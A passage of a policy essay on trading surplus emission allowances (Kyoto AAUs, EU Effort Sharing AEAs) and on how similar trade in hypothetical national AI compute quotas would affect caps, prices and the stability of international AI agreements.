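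In December 2020 Prime Minister Scott Morrison told Pacific leaders that Australia would not need the surplus, because new projections showed that the country could reach its target without it. He gave up the units but did not concede that using them would have been wrong.

At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, governments agreed that only emission cuts from 2021 onwards count under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which covers trade between countries. Countries therefore cannot use AAUs to meet their Paris targets. Governments made an exception for some older CDM credits from projects registered since 2013.

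New surplus is harder to exclude. In 2016 Grubb warned that China might far outperform its target as its economy changed. He wrote that if rich countries' carbon markets had grown into a single global market by 2020, a Chinese surplus could have overwhelmed it and become much larger than Russia's. No such market developed, but the incentive he described still exists wherever a country sets a target above its likely emissions.

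Article 6 requires a "corresponding adjustment" that is meant to prevent double counting. A country that sells an emission cut must add the same amount to its reported emissions. Suppose a country has a target of 100 million tonnes and would emit 70 million without any new policy. If it sells credits for 10 million tonnes from a project that cut nothing, its adjusted emissions rise to 80 million. It still meets its target, while the buyer emits 10 million tonnes more. Joint Implementation had the same problem in Russia and Ukraine.

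The Glasgow rules address it by setting conditions on each transaction. Traded cuts must be real, verified and additional, and governments must explain how their trades avoid a net increase in global emissions. Baselines should be conservative and below business as usual. These conditions make it harder to sell a surplus that doesn't come from real cuts, as Ukraine did when it sold AAUs to Japan. But when two governments trade directly, they largely decide how to meet the conditions, and outside reviewers can criticise a deal but not block it.

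A separate UN mechanism supervises projects more closely, somewhat as Track 2 did under Joint Implementation. UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* announced the mechanism's first credits, for a clean-cooking project. The supervisory body had asked for an updated calculation method before it approved them. Such checks can reduce the number of worthless credits, but they do not strengthen a host country's weak target.

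Article 6 of the Paris Agreement has no equivalent of Article 3.7ter. Under Kyoto, governments could cancel excess allowances because every country had a fixed number of them, in the same unit and for the same years. Paris targets take many forms, and Grubb called the lack of common metrics and a shared accounting system a major omission. To cancel the surplus from a weak target, governments would first have to agree on how many tonnes that target allows.

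## The European Union's trade in unused national allocations since 2013

EU governments kept trading surplus allowances with one another after the market for AAUs collapsed. Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had sold AAUs tied to green investment, sold the new European units to Germany in 2022, and Slovakia sold some to Ireland in 2023. The disclosed prices were €1 or less, but some governments are preparing for prices of €100 or more for the years to 2030.

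### How the allocations work

The EU's company-level carbon market covers power stations and large factories. National governments are responsible for most other emissions, including those from transport, buildings, farming, waste and small industry. Each government receives a yearly limit, divided into annual emission allocations (AEAs) of one tonne each. The Effort Sharing Decision set the rules for 2013–2020, and the Effort Sharing Regulation sets them for 2021–2030.

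Under the Decision, each state's limits followed a straight line from a starting point in 2013 to a target for 2020. According to the European Commission's *Achievements under 2013-2020 effort sharing*, a state's 2013 emissions could not exceed its average for 2008–2010. Kyoto's Article 3.7ter used the same three years, but the Decision applied its starting point to each member separately.

This removed the surplus left over from the economic collapse of the 1990s but did not prevent a new one, because poorer states received targets that left room for growth. Before adjustments for changes in the carbon market's coverage, the Czech allocation rose from 65.5 million tonnes in 2013 to 69.8 million in 2020, while Germany's fell from 495.7 million to 431.1 million. A state whose emissions grew less than planners had allowed for had spare AEAs.

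States could save unused AEAs for later years, with limits if the surplus grew large, and borrow up to 5% of the following year's AEAs. Each year they could also use credits from projects outside the EU equal to up to 3% of their 2005 emissions, and twelve states could use another 1%.

Under Article 3(5) of the Decision (EUR-Lex, 2013), a state that was complying with the Decision could sell the part of its allocation that exceeded its emissions for the year. With an allocation of 50 million and emissions of 45 million, it could sell 5 million. Like Kyoto's reserve, the rule stopped governments from selling AEAs they needed but let them sell their entire surplus.

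A state that exceeded its limit had to make up 1.08 times the shortfall the following year. It also had to submit a corrective plan and temporarily lost the right to sell. The Commission could open an infringement procedure, which can end in the EU's Court of Justice.

The Regulation is stricter. A 2023 revision raised the required EU-wide cut for 2030 from 30% to 40% below 2005 levels, with national targets between 10% and 50%. It also recalculated each state's annual limits from 2026 onwards, starting from its average emissions in 2021–2023. States can no longer use international credits, though some, including Ireland, can cancel a limited number of carbon market allowances to help meet their targets.

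### The sales for 2013–2020

The table lists the sales for which at least some terms are public.

| Seller | Buyer | Signed | AEAs (million) | Price per AEA | Promised use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Malta | late 2016 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Bulgaria | Germany | October 2022 | 3.79 | €1.00 | schools and kindergartens |
| Czech Republic | Germany | October 2022 | 3.79 | €1.00 | home renovation |
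| Hungary | Germany | October 2022 | probably 3.79 | blacked out | electric buses |
| Slovakia | Ireland | February 2023 | 4.15 | €0.70 | climate measures |

Malta's purchases are the least documented. Novinite, a Bulgarian news site, reports that according to Jason Azzopardi, an opposition politician, they cost €180,000 a year, or €1.4 million for the whole period. These figures are consistent, but calculating a price per tonne would also require the number of AEAs. Azzopardi complained that the government had made the deal in secret. *The Shift News' Why are taxpayers forking out €1.4m to permit more air pollution?* also criticised the cost.

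Germany's needs were much larger. In 2021 its environment ministry was already holding confidential talks with possible sellers, and Clean Energy Wire's *Germany must buy 22 mio CO2 allocations following EU climate target miss* put the shortfall at 22 million AEAs. The German economy ministry (BMWK) later announced contracts with Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Hungary for more than 11 million AEAs in *Germany acquires emission allowances for failures to meet climate targets* (2022).

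The contracts are available from FragDenStaat, a German freedom-of-information platform. The Bulgarian contract, *Agreement for the Purchase of Annual Emission Allocation Units* (FragDenStaat, 2022), and the Czech contract (FragDenStaat, 2022) each cover 3,789,668 AEAs. The volume and price are redacted in the Hungarian contract (FragDenStaat, 2022), but Hungary probably sold the same amount, because three equal shares would come to 11.37 million, which fits the ministry's total.

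Germany also took options to buy more at €1. The Czech option was for 7,579,336 AEAs, exactly twice the basic volume, so Germany could have bought all 11.37 million from the Czech Republic if the other two sellers had failed to deliver.

Bulgaria sold AEAs to Germany even though it had exceeded its own allocation in some years. It went over in 2017, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany’s climate obligations under the EU Effort Sharing scheme*, and early data for 2020 put it over again. It could probably sell because it had saved AEAs from other years. Bulgaria's Ministry of Environment and Water's *Minister Karamfilova signed an agreement with Germany* (2022) presents the sale as the country's right after beating its target for the whole period.

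Ireland exceeded its 2020 limit by about 7 million tonnes. It covered part of this with project credits and bought 4.15 million AEAs from Slovakia for €2.9 million, a minister told the lower house of parliament (Oireachtas, 2023). The government signed the agreement on 14 February 2023, three days before the EU's deadline. Parliament debated the terms in late March, after Slovakia had delivered the AEAs.

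### Why the price was so low

As under Kyoto, supply far exceeded demand. The EU had aimed to cut these emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2020 but cut them by 16.3%. Measured against 2005 emissions of about 2.5 billion tonnes, the extra six percentage points come to roughly 150 million tonnes in 2020 alone. By comparison, the German and Irish purchases total about 15.5 million AEAs. Buyers could not use the AEAs for any year after 2020, so sellers had little reason to wait for a better price.

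Project credits competed with AEAs here too. According to another Oireachtas (2023) record, 2.94 million credits and the Slovak AEAs cost Ireland €5.02 million in total. Subtracting the €2.9 million for the AEAs leaves about €0.72 per credit, almost the same as the price of an AEA.

The Commission states on its page that trading and saving did not increase the EU's total emissions and only changed where and when the reductions took place. Critics of AAU sales would object that the sellers would not have used most of these AEAs.

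Like Italy's last-minute AAU purchase, these deals came too late to raise emissions in the years they covered, but they spared Germany and Ireland a stricter limit afterwards. Without the Slovak AEAs, Ireland would have lost 4.48 million AEAs from its 2021 allocation (4.15 million × 1.08). Germany and Ireland together would have lost about 16.8 million. Governments expect a shortage in the period those AEAs cover. Replacing Ireland's at €100 each would cost €448 million, about 150 times what it paid Slovakia.

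### What the money bought

Bulgaria promised to spend its €3.79 million on about 15 school and kindergarten projects. According to the contract, the projects should save 1,170 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 35,100 tonnes over 30 years. The 30-year total equals 9 tonnes for every thousand AEAs sold.

The Czech Republic added its proceeds to the existing successor to its Green Savings programme. In October 2022 that programme had unfunded applications worth €352 million, which would save 369,000 tonnes a year. The table is based on the assumption that the German money, after management costs, achieved the average saving per euro of those applications. Savings for both countries are counted over 15 years, the period Czech planners used for their AAU sales.

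| | Bulgaria | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds | €3.79 million | €3.79 million |
| Tonnes saved per year | 1,170 | about 3,500 |
| Tonnes saved over 15 years | 17,550 | about 52,000 |
| Tonnes saved per thousand AEAs sold | 5 | 14 |

The Czech plan for the AAU money had been to save 182 tonnes per thousand. The difference is mainly due to price, since €1 buys about a tenth of what €10 did. Even these small figures are generous, because they count all the savings from the Czech investment, while the grant covers at most half the cost.

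The contracts are stricter than many of the old AAU deals. Each seller guarantees that no law already requires the programme and that the money adds to existing public funding. The seller must spend all the money within five years and pay for independent audits, and Germany can inspect the projects. If a seller misuses money, Germany can demand repayment within a month. The Czech contract makes an exception if the government took all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse.

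Disputes under the Bulgarian contract go to private arbitration in Berlin under German law, not to the EU's court. The guarantee about extra funding would be hard to test in any case, because the Czech proceeds equal about 1% of the value of the waiting applications and nobody can observe how much the government would have spent without them.

A buyer keeps its units if the seller defaults after delivery, as under the green investment schemes. If Germany ends its contract with Bulgaria because of such a default, the unspent money can go to a non-profit organisation in Bulgaria.

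### Deficits and prices to 2030

The European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026*, published in November 2026, projects that the EU as a whole will cut emissions by 38.5% by 2030, short of its 40% target. The gap is nearly 40 million tonnes in 2030, based on 2005 emissions of about 2.5 billion tonnes. The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind* (2026) reports that nine states are not making enough progress and will have to submit corrective plans. Cyprus is one of them and will have three months to submit its plan, the Cyprus News Agency reported.

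Ireland has one of the widest gaps between projected and required emissions cuts. The Irish Environmental Protection Agency's *Assessment of EU Compliance* projects a cut of at most 23% by 2030, against a target of 42%. The country's fiscal council estimates that AEAs could cost €5 billion to €16 billion on current policies, or €3 billion to €10 billion with further measures, according to the Irish Examiner's *How much will shortfalls in EU climate targets cost Ireland?*. The climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, accepts that Ireland will miss its targets but does not know what this will cost.

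Austria's finance ministry commissioned a study of the country's position, *Strategische Flexibilitäten zur Zielerreichung Österreichs im ESR* (BMF, 2023). It found a shortfall of 3.7 million to 50.8 million tonnes over 2021–2030, depending on new policies and on how far Austria could use the Regulation's other options. Buying enough AEAs to cover it would cost €370 million to €5.9 billion.

Germany, France, Italy and Poland are the main sources of the EU's shortfall, according to the same study. They account for 72% of it with existing policies and 138% with planned policies, which implies that the other states would together have a surplus in the second case. The supply of AEAs therefore depends heavily on whether smaller states carry out the policies they have announced. The projections date from 2023, and the Commission set new allocations in April 2026, so the exact shares are out of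 date.

Malta, the first buyer in the table, now has to cut emissions by 19% from 2005 levels by 2030, according to the Government of Malta (2026).

#### Will an AEA cost €100?

The Austrian study assumes that an AEA will cost between €100 and €143 in 2030. It takes these figures from possible prices in the company-level carbon market because past AEA deals were too few to be a useful guide. The two prices need not match, since companies trade daily on a large market, whereas governments negotiate AEA prices in pairs, as the campaign group Transport & Environment (2024) points out.

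The balance between deficits and surpluses matters more. If the states in surplus have more AEAs than the others need, the price could fall towards zero, as it did in 2015 when Italy settled its Kyoto account. If they have fewer, a few sellers could charge as much as a government would pay to avoid an infringement case. The Commission will check compliance for 2021–2025 in 2027 and for 2026–2030 in 2032, so the price could differ greatly between the two dates.

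Politics could also lower the price. Paul Deane, a climate expert at University College Cork, told the Irish Examiner that he expects the EU to soften its approach once governments see the cost. This is plausible because four of the largest members are likely to be short of allocations. If the EU did so, a government that had bought early at a high price would have wasted much of its money.

The Austrian study nevertheless recommends buying early and gradually, as a supplement to cuts at home, because it expects prices to rise. Germany and Ireland both bought cheaply for 2020. The German state secretary Sven Giegold said that his country was "getting off lightly" this time, and the government of the day aimed to avoid buying again. The Irish government told parliament that future AEAs would probably cost far more than 70 cents.

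### Fewer sales, or more acceptable ones

Recalculating limits from recent emissions did the most to reduce the surplus. But a new starting point does not help much if the final target is generous, and the EU still had far more AEAs than it needed in 2020. The 40% target for 2030 turned the expected surplus into an expected shortage.

The limits on transfers did little to restrain sales, because a state could sell any allocations it did not need to cover its emissions. Few states bought AEAs for 2013–2020 because few were short of them, and some of those that were could use project credits instead.

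Strong enforcement makes a limit credible, and in the EU it probably also increases demand for surplus AEAs. Ireland and Germany cannot leave the effort sharing system while they remain in the EU, whereas Canada could leave Kyoto without a penalty. Ireland bought AEAs from Slovakia partly because a shortfall could have led to a court case and damaged its reputation.

The spending conditions offset very little of the sales and mainly made the trade easier to defend. Giegold could tell German voters that all the money would go into additional climate action abroad, although the Bulgarian contract allows up to €570,000, or 15% of the proceeds, to be spent on management and publicity.

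Disclosure improved less than might be expected under a common regulator. States had to report a summary of their transfers to the Commission, and Ireland published its price and volume. Germany and its sellers agreed to keep their prices and volumes confidential until the options expired, and these figures are still hidden in the published copy of the Hungarian contract.

Repeated recalculation can also reward states for delaying cuts, because higher emissions in the reference years can lead to a higher limit. The EU reduced this risk in 2023 by choosing 2021–2023 as the new reference years, since two of the three had already ended when it adopted the revision. If governments expect another reset in the 2030s, they will have some reason to postpone cuts until the reference years have passed.

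## National compute quotas: who would have a surplus and whether they would sell it

No global cap on AI computing power ("compute") exists, so no government has held a compute quota. Any account of who would sell one is an inference from a few proposals, data on where AI chips are, and what governments did with their spare AAUs and AEAs.

### Proposals with quotas or permits

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, published in July 2026 in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, open their research to outsiders and inspect each other's data centres. Other countries join later.

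Tradable permits enter the scenario in the early 2030s, when AI and robots are making the economy grow so fast that governments cap compute and robots to limit growth to about one doubling a year. The US cap for 2032 is equivalent to 5 billion H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common yardstick), and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the permits are not one of the plan's core principles and that governments would pass the revenue on to their citizens. The group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

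The sellers in this scheme are governments and the buyers are mostly companies. Kokotajlo's account has no rule for sales between governments. The critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects more broadly that the plan gives governments no procedure for settling disputes over compute. In the scenario, a majority of nations, weighted by "bargaining clout", decides which training practices are unsafe. Kokotajlo replied that governments would have to handle such matters case by case, and that this would still be better than no agreement. A sale of unused quota from Brazil to the United States, for example, would presumably be one of those cases.

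*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes a different scheme. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would need permits for what they use. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier. For example, a run that uses 100 units of compute would need 80 permits at a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 at a multiplier of 1.5.

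Developers could trade these permits, but states would not have quotas. Countries without AI companies would therefore have no unused units to sell, but they would benefit from the auction revenue, which could pay for auditors and testing facilities there. This would not guarantee a tight cap, and Christoph acknowledges that the EU's carbon market started with too many permits and that prices crashed. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) also have companies trade, with the aim of rewarding efficient use of compute.

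Other proposals leave nothing to trade. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above about 10²². They would also ban clusters of more than about 16 H100s, worth some $500,000, outside monitored sites. These limits are the same everywhere and apply to each run or site separately, so a country that trains no models does not free room for another to train larger ones. The draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) likewise uses "cap" to mean a ban above a threshold.

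Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, small states would have no quota to offer, but they could still bargain over whether to join. Members could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips.

### The American chip allocations of 2025

The nearest precedent for national compute quotas is the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The framework capped exports of computing power to most countries (Egan, 2025). The default cap was about 50,000 advanced chips per country for 2025–2027, and a government could double it by signing a security arrangement with Washington. Close allies were exempt. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of it.

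The same default cap applied to countries as different as India and Malta, so some countries would probably have left much of theirs unused. They could not have sold the surplus, because the caps limited what exporters could ship to a country and gave its government no unit to transfer. If India wanted more chips, it had to negotiate with Washington.

A right to transfer unused room would also have worked against the framework's purpose, which, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, was to stop Chinese firms and researchers from getting restricted chips anywhere in the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the difficulty this created: demand for compute was growing too fast for all the data centres to be on American soil, but each foreign site added a route by which chips could leak. A commentary from Fudan University notes that a later US draft rule,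 which would have reviewed chip exports in tiers by amount of compute, came to nothing.

### How the allocation rule decides who has a surplus

In 2025 the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute and the EU less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts China's share at 15%, which leaves about 5% for all other countries.

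Suppose governments set a cap equal to current use, which the table counts as 100 units. The other rows show each group's quota under three rules, with the difference from its current use in brackets. The calculations use rounded population and GDP figures.

| | United States | China | EU | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Quota by population | 4 (−71) | 17 (+2) | 6 (+1) | 73 (+68) |
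| Quota by economic size | 26 (−49) | 17 (+2) | 18 (+13) | 39 (+34) |
| Equal quota for each UN member | 0.5 (−74.5) | 0.5 (−14.5) | 14 (+9) | 85 (+80) |

If quotas match current use, nobody has a surplus at the start. Under the other rules, the surplus is between 49 and 89 units out of 100. Under Kyoto, the countries with limits emitted 19% less than their combined allotment. Every spare unit in the table has a potential buyer because the cap is no larger than current use, whereas Kyoto's sellers had billions of AAUs that nobody needed. A price near zero, like the one Italy paid in 2015, would therefore be unlikely until the cap exceeded demand.

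The United States would probably not sign a treaty that forced it to buy quota for most of the compute it already uses. A more likely bargain, though this is a guess, would let the leading countries keep roughly what they have and give other countries extra quota in return for joining. If that extra quota came to 20 units on top of the 100, and the recipients could not use it, it would be hot air from the first day. Kyoto's negotiators made a similar bargain with Russia and Ukraine.

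#### Who could ask for a generous share

Russia got its terms partly because the treaty needed it. A compute cap would most need the countries that make chips or the machines that produce them, and Plan A is meant to include every country that controls part of the chip supply chain. The United States has already drawn Japan and the Netherlands into its export controls, though they were unwilling, according to The Cairo Review. South Korea is perhaps the clearest candidate for a surplus. It is a major producer of memory chips, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues list it among the US allies with no major publicly known AI clusters in operation, along with Australia and Italy. If quotas were proportional to economic size, South Korea, Australia and Italy would together receive about 5% of the cap, as much as the whole EU uses now.

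Their leverage may be weaker than this suggests. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's previous scenario, describes the chip companies and factories outside the United States and China as in "client states kept on very short leashes". It predicts that other governments will join as observers with little real vote, in exchange for data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. If so, the leaders would decide how much quota other countries got and have little reason to give them much more than they could use.

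#### Growth instead of collapse

Kyoto's surplus came from economies that shrank after the base year. Compute is growing so fast that quotas based on past use would create shortages instead. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an estimate that the computing power behind frontier AI models doubles every six months. If a country's use grew at that pace, a quota based on its use two years earlier would cover only a sixteenth of its current use.

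Even with quotas that started at current capacity, countries that built slowly could gain a surplus if quotas rose with the cap. Plan A limits the growth of compute production to a factor of four a year. If a country started with 10 units of capacity and a quota of 10, and its quota quadrupled every year while its capacity only doubled, it would have 20 spare units after one year and 120 after two.

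Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Countries without enough power or capital would take even longer.

A single country's compute capacity could also collapse suddenly. Iran's military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including OpenAI's planned data centre in the Emirates. A country that lost its clusters in a war would be left with a quota based on capacity it no longer had, which is close to Russia's position in the 1990s.

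#### Location or ownership

A treaty would also have to decide which country's quota a data centre counts against. An American-owned data centre in the United Arab Emirates, for example, could count against either country's quota. If compute counted against the owner's country, many host countries would have a surplus, because foreign-owned data centres would not use their quotas.

A country could also have unused quota because its demand is met abroad. Korean companies, for example, can rent computing power from American data centres. If that compute counts against the American quota, South Korea would appear to have a surplus even though its people use AI heavily. Selling the spare quota to the United States would then partly move it to where Koreans already do their computing. Russia's spare AAUs did not correspond to Russian demand met abroad.

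### Sell now or keep it for later

Whether a state sold its surplus would depend heavily on how long its quota lasted. If the quota expired every year, a state that could not use it would gain from selling at almost any price, as Slovakia did when it sold AEAs to Ireland for €0.70. If states could save unused units, they would compare today's price with what they expected the units to be worth later.

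Saved units would quickly lose importance. If the cap grew fourfold a year, units equal to 1% of today's cap would equal only 0.06% of the cap two years later. Better software would probably also let companies do the same work with less compute. Russia could assume that a saved AAU would cover a tonne of emissions whenever it needed one, but a government that hoarded compute units would hold something that lost value over time, as old computers do.

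A permanent share of the cap is a different asset from one year's unused units. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, once AI can do all essential work, growth is limited mainly by the equipment AI runs on, such as chips and robots, and the owners of that equipment receive a growing fraction of all income. If the model is correct, a permanent right to 1% of the world's compute could become worth far more than it is today, so a well-advised government would sell its unused units year by year and keep the share.

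#### What a buyer could pay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life. A company that would otherwise wait a year for room under the cap could therefore pay up to that much for enough quota to avoid the wait and be no worse off. That is about three months' revenue for the data centre, which earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. For a rough comparison, Ukraine earned about €470 million from all its AAU sales.

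The $550 million is an upper limit because it assumes that only the cap holds the company back, whereas many projects are waiting for power. Competition among sellers would also push the price down. A large holder might limit its sales to keep the price up, as economists expected Russia to do, but with many states in surplus, each would have little influence on the price.

### Renting instead of selling

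A state that plans to build its own data centres has a reason to rent out its quota for a few years. If South Korea began several large projects on the day the treaty took effect, more than three years would pass before they could use any of its quota. Renting it out until then would not reduce South Korea's own computing power.

Whether a state does better by renting out its quota each year or selling several years' use at once depends on how prices change. Suppose it can sell five years' use for $500 million, or rent the quota out one year at a time, starting at $100 million for the first year.

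| Annual rent | Total over five years |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | $3,100 million |
| Stays the same | $500 million |
| Halves every year | $194 million |

The first case is plausible if the cap is tight and AI becomes much more valuable. The third resembles the AAU market after 2010, when project credits arrived in large numbers. A poor government that needs money at once might take the $500 million even if it expected rents to rise, and a buyer with better forecasts could profit from that. Slovakia's loss on the Interblue sale shows that a government can do badly when it knows the market less well than the buyer, or when its officials do not try to get a good price.

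Renting out quota carries a risk that Kyoto's sellers never faced, because a small state could not force an AI power to switch off its chips or find another quota when the lease ended. Plan A includes switches that can destroy new data centres if the agreement breaks down, but each leader would control the other's switches, and a small state renting out its quota would control none. Unless the treaty enforced leases, a buyer could keep using the quota after a long lease ended, having paid only the original rent.

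#### Hosting

A state could avoid that problem by letting foreign companies build on its own soil under its quota. It would keep the land, the permits and the power supply, and could tax the site. Plan A encourages building abroad for a different reason. It suggests that the United States build new data centres in places such as Mongolia, and China in places such as Canada, so that each country can destroy the other's without starting a world war. A host would get investment, but also a military target on its territory.

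A country earns less from hosting data centres than it appears to if foreigners own the equipment. Growiec and colleagues assume that income from foreign-owned capital goes abroad, so a country with many foreign data centres could produce a great deal of AI and keep little of the resulting income. Its gain would depend on the taxes and fees it negotiated at the start.

Countries that build slowly would find it harder to host projects. A project in Germany takes about 18 months longer than one in the United States, an estimated loss of roughly $800 million per 100 megawatts. The host would have to make up for that loss with cheap quota or other benefits. Countries that have spare quota because they cannot build quickly would therefore more often rent it out for use elsewhere.

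### Payment in access to AI

A country that gave up its quota would still need AI for its companies, hospitals and army, and would have to buy it from the countries that had its quota. It may therefore prefer to exchange its quota for computing time or guaranteed access to the best models rather than for money.

Most countries now have little to offer for such access except money. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that the American plan treats the rest of the world as a market and gives allies few benefits. The U.S. government has since set up a programme in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of AI technology, with priority for export licences and federal financing. A state with spare quota could ask for such a package at a discount, and an American negotiator would probably prefer that to paying cash because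 it would also bring business to American companies. Japan did something similar with its AAU money in Ukraine.

Access to AI models is harder for a quota seller to secure than cash, because the supplier can withdraw a model, offer an older version or change the terms after the quota is transferred. Plan A would reduce this risk by spreading comparable AI systems across several countries and companies, so that a dissatisfied seller could switch suppliers. Where one or two companies are far ahead, a cautious government would ask for access in yearly instalments and release its quota on the same schedule.

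### Ties to one leader

Any AAU buyer could buy from any seller, and the political objections to Russian or Ukrainian units concerned how the money would be spent. With compute, many holders would sell only to the United States or only to China. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI in June 2026 under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supplies needed for AI. Its members include Argentina and Australia. A country that relies on American chips or military protection would take a large risk by selling quota to China, even though the declaration does not oblige anyone to sell to the United States.

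Being able to sell only to American buyers would lower the price a holder gets. If an American buyer would pay up to $100 million for a quota and a Chinese buyer up to $80 million, a holder free to choose between them should get at least $80 million. If the holder can deal only with the American buyer, that buyer has to offer only more than the quota is worth to the holder unused, which may be close to nothing. Allies could resist by negotiating together, but each would be tempted to make its own deal first.

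Countries outside both camps would be in a better position. India, for example, would have a very large surplus if quotas followed population, and it could plausibly bargain with both leaders. It might also use the quota itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that if India cut its building times by a year, it would move from fifth to second in their ranking of ten countries as places to build a data centre.

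### Pressure not to sell

The buyer's rival would probably oppose a sale most strongly. *Introducing Plan A* gives an example of why the United States and China would want to limit each other's growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. If the United States could buy enough quota to grow faster, China would have much less reason to stay in the agreement. It might insist on a veto over sales or a cap on purchases, like the 2% limit agreed in Doha.

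A country might also pay a third country to leave its quota unused. European governments gave up little when they cancelled AAUs in 2015, but spare compute quota could be worth billions. A holder would therefore expect compensation for cancelling it, and could invite offers both from countries that want to use the quota and from those that want it left unused.

Some holders would refuse to sell because they wanted to build their own AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that middle-sized powers could produce frontier models together and must do so to protect their sovereignty. Under a cap, the members of such a partnership would have to pool their quotas, and each sale to a leader would leave the partnership with less compute. The plan would be expensive, and large projects planned in Australia and France will at best match what the leading companies built years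 earlier. But even a government that doubted the partnership would catch up might keep its quota for it to avoid depending on a foreign company. Russia similarly held on to its AAUs partly for political reasons.

Voters could object to a sale as well. Critics of AAU sales complained that governments were allowing more pollution for money. People who fear AI would make a similar complaint about selling compute quota, and people who want the jobs and data centres at home would also object. Renting or hosting would be easier to defend to those who want the jobs than an outright sale, but would not satisfy those who fear AI.

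## What sales of unused compute quotas would do to a cap

Suppose governments cap the world's AI compute at 100 units. The leading AI state has a quota of 40 units and its main rival has a quota of 30, and both use their full quotas. The other states together have 30 but use only 5, which leaves 25 units for sale. If the leader buys all 25, the world uses exactly 100 units and stays within the cap, but the leader's compute rises from 40 units to 65.

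| Case | World total in use | Leader | Rival | Others | Leader's compute as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales, unused quotas expire | 75 | 40 | 30 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Leader buys 25 | 100 | 65 | 30 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Leader and rival buy 12.5 each | 100 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Rival buys 25 | 100 | 40 | 55 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Others build data centres and use their whole quota | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 1.3 |

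### Total compute in use

As with the AAU sales, the rise from 75 units to 100 can be compared with the cap or with what would have happened without the sale. Which comparison is right depends on how governments chose the cap. Full use is acceptable if they judged 100 units to be safe, but if they judged 75 to be safe and added 25 to persuade more states to join, a sale raises use above the limit they wanted.

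Under a tight cap, buyers would probably purchase the whole surplus, which they did not do under Kyoto. The extra compute may not matter much for progress in algorithms, though. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists past improvements in AI algorithms and estimates how many developers could have made under various caps. Even doubling a cap had a relatively small effect on that number. The comparison is loose because those caps applied to single developers, not the whole world. A third more compute would have a larger effect on how many AI systems companies could run and how large a model they could train.

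### Why it matters who buys

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether Japan or Italy emits it. But compute gives a state power over other states, so its effect depends on how much compute those states have. In the table, world use is 100 units whether the leader or the rival buys the surplus. If the leader buys it, the leader has more than twice its rival's compute, but if the rival buys it, the leader loses its lead.

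*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides a model for estimating what such a shift would do to an agreement. In the model, two countries stop developing more capable AI, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. The follower is six months behind the leader. If it cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, but if it cheated after two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more chips. The less time the leader has to react, the more inspection it takes to deter cheating. With Gan's illustrative values, inspection costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months.

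A purchase by the follower would have the same effect as growth. If the rival in the table bought 12.5 units, its compute would rise from 30 to 42.5, the same increase as about three months of growth at Gan's rate. The agreement would then last about 16 months. If the rival bought all 25 units, the agreement would last less than 14 months.

Purchases by the leader can shorten the agreement too, because the follower also has to fear that the leader will advance in secret. In one of Gan's variants, a leader that cheats gains a decisive advantage once it has made as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months. Cooperation in that variant lasts 12.4 months, but it would last only about 8 months if purchases raised the leader's total from 40 units to 65.

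Rivals might act against the buyer before the agreement fails. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to respond to any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A purchase that took the leader from 40 units to 65 could look like such a bid even if the treaty allowed it.

The leader could also reach 65 units without buying quota if its companies built data centres in the other states and used those states' quotas. The treaty's accounts would show 40 units for the leader, 30 for the rival and 30 for the others. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, found that foreign companies already operated about 53% of them by investment value, and that only 11% had confirmed domestic operators.

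### The "dry tinder" objection

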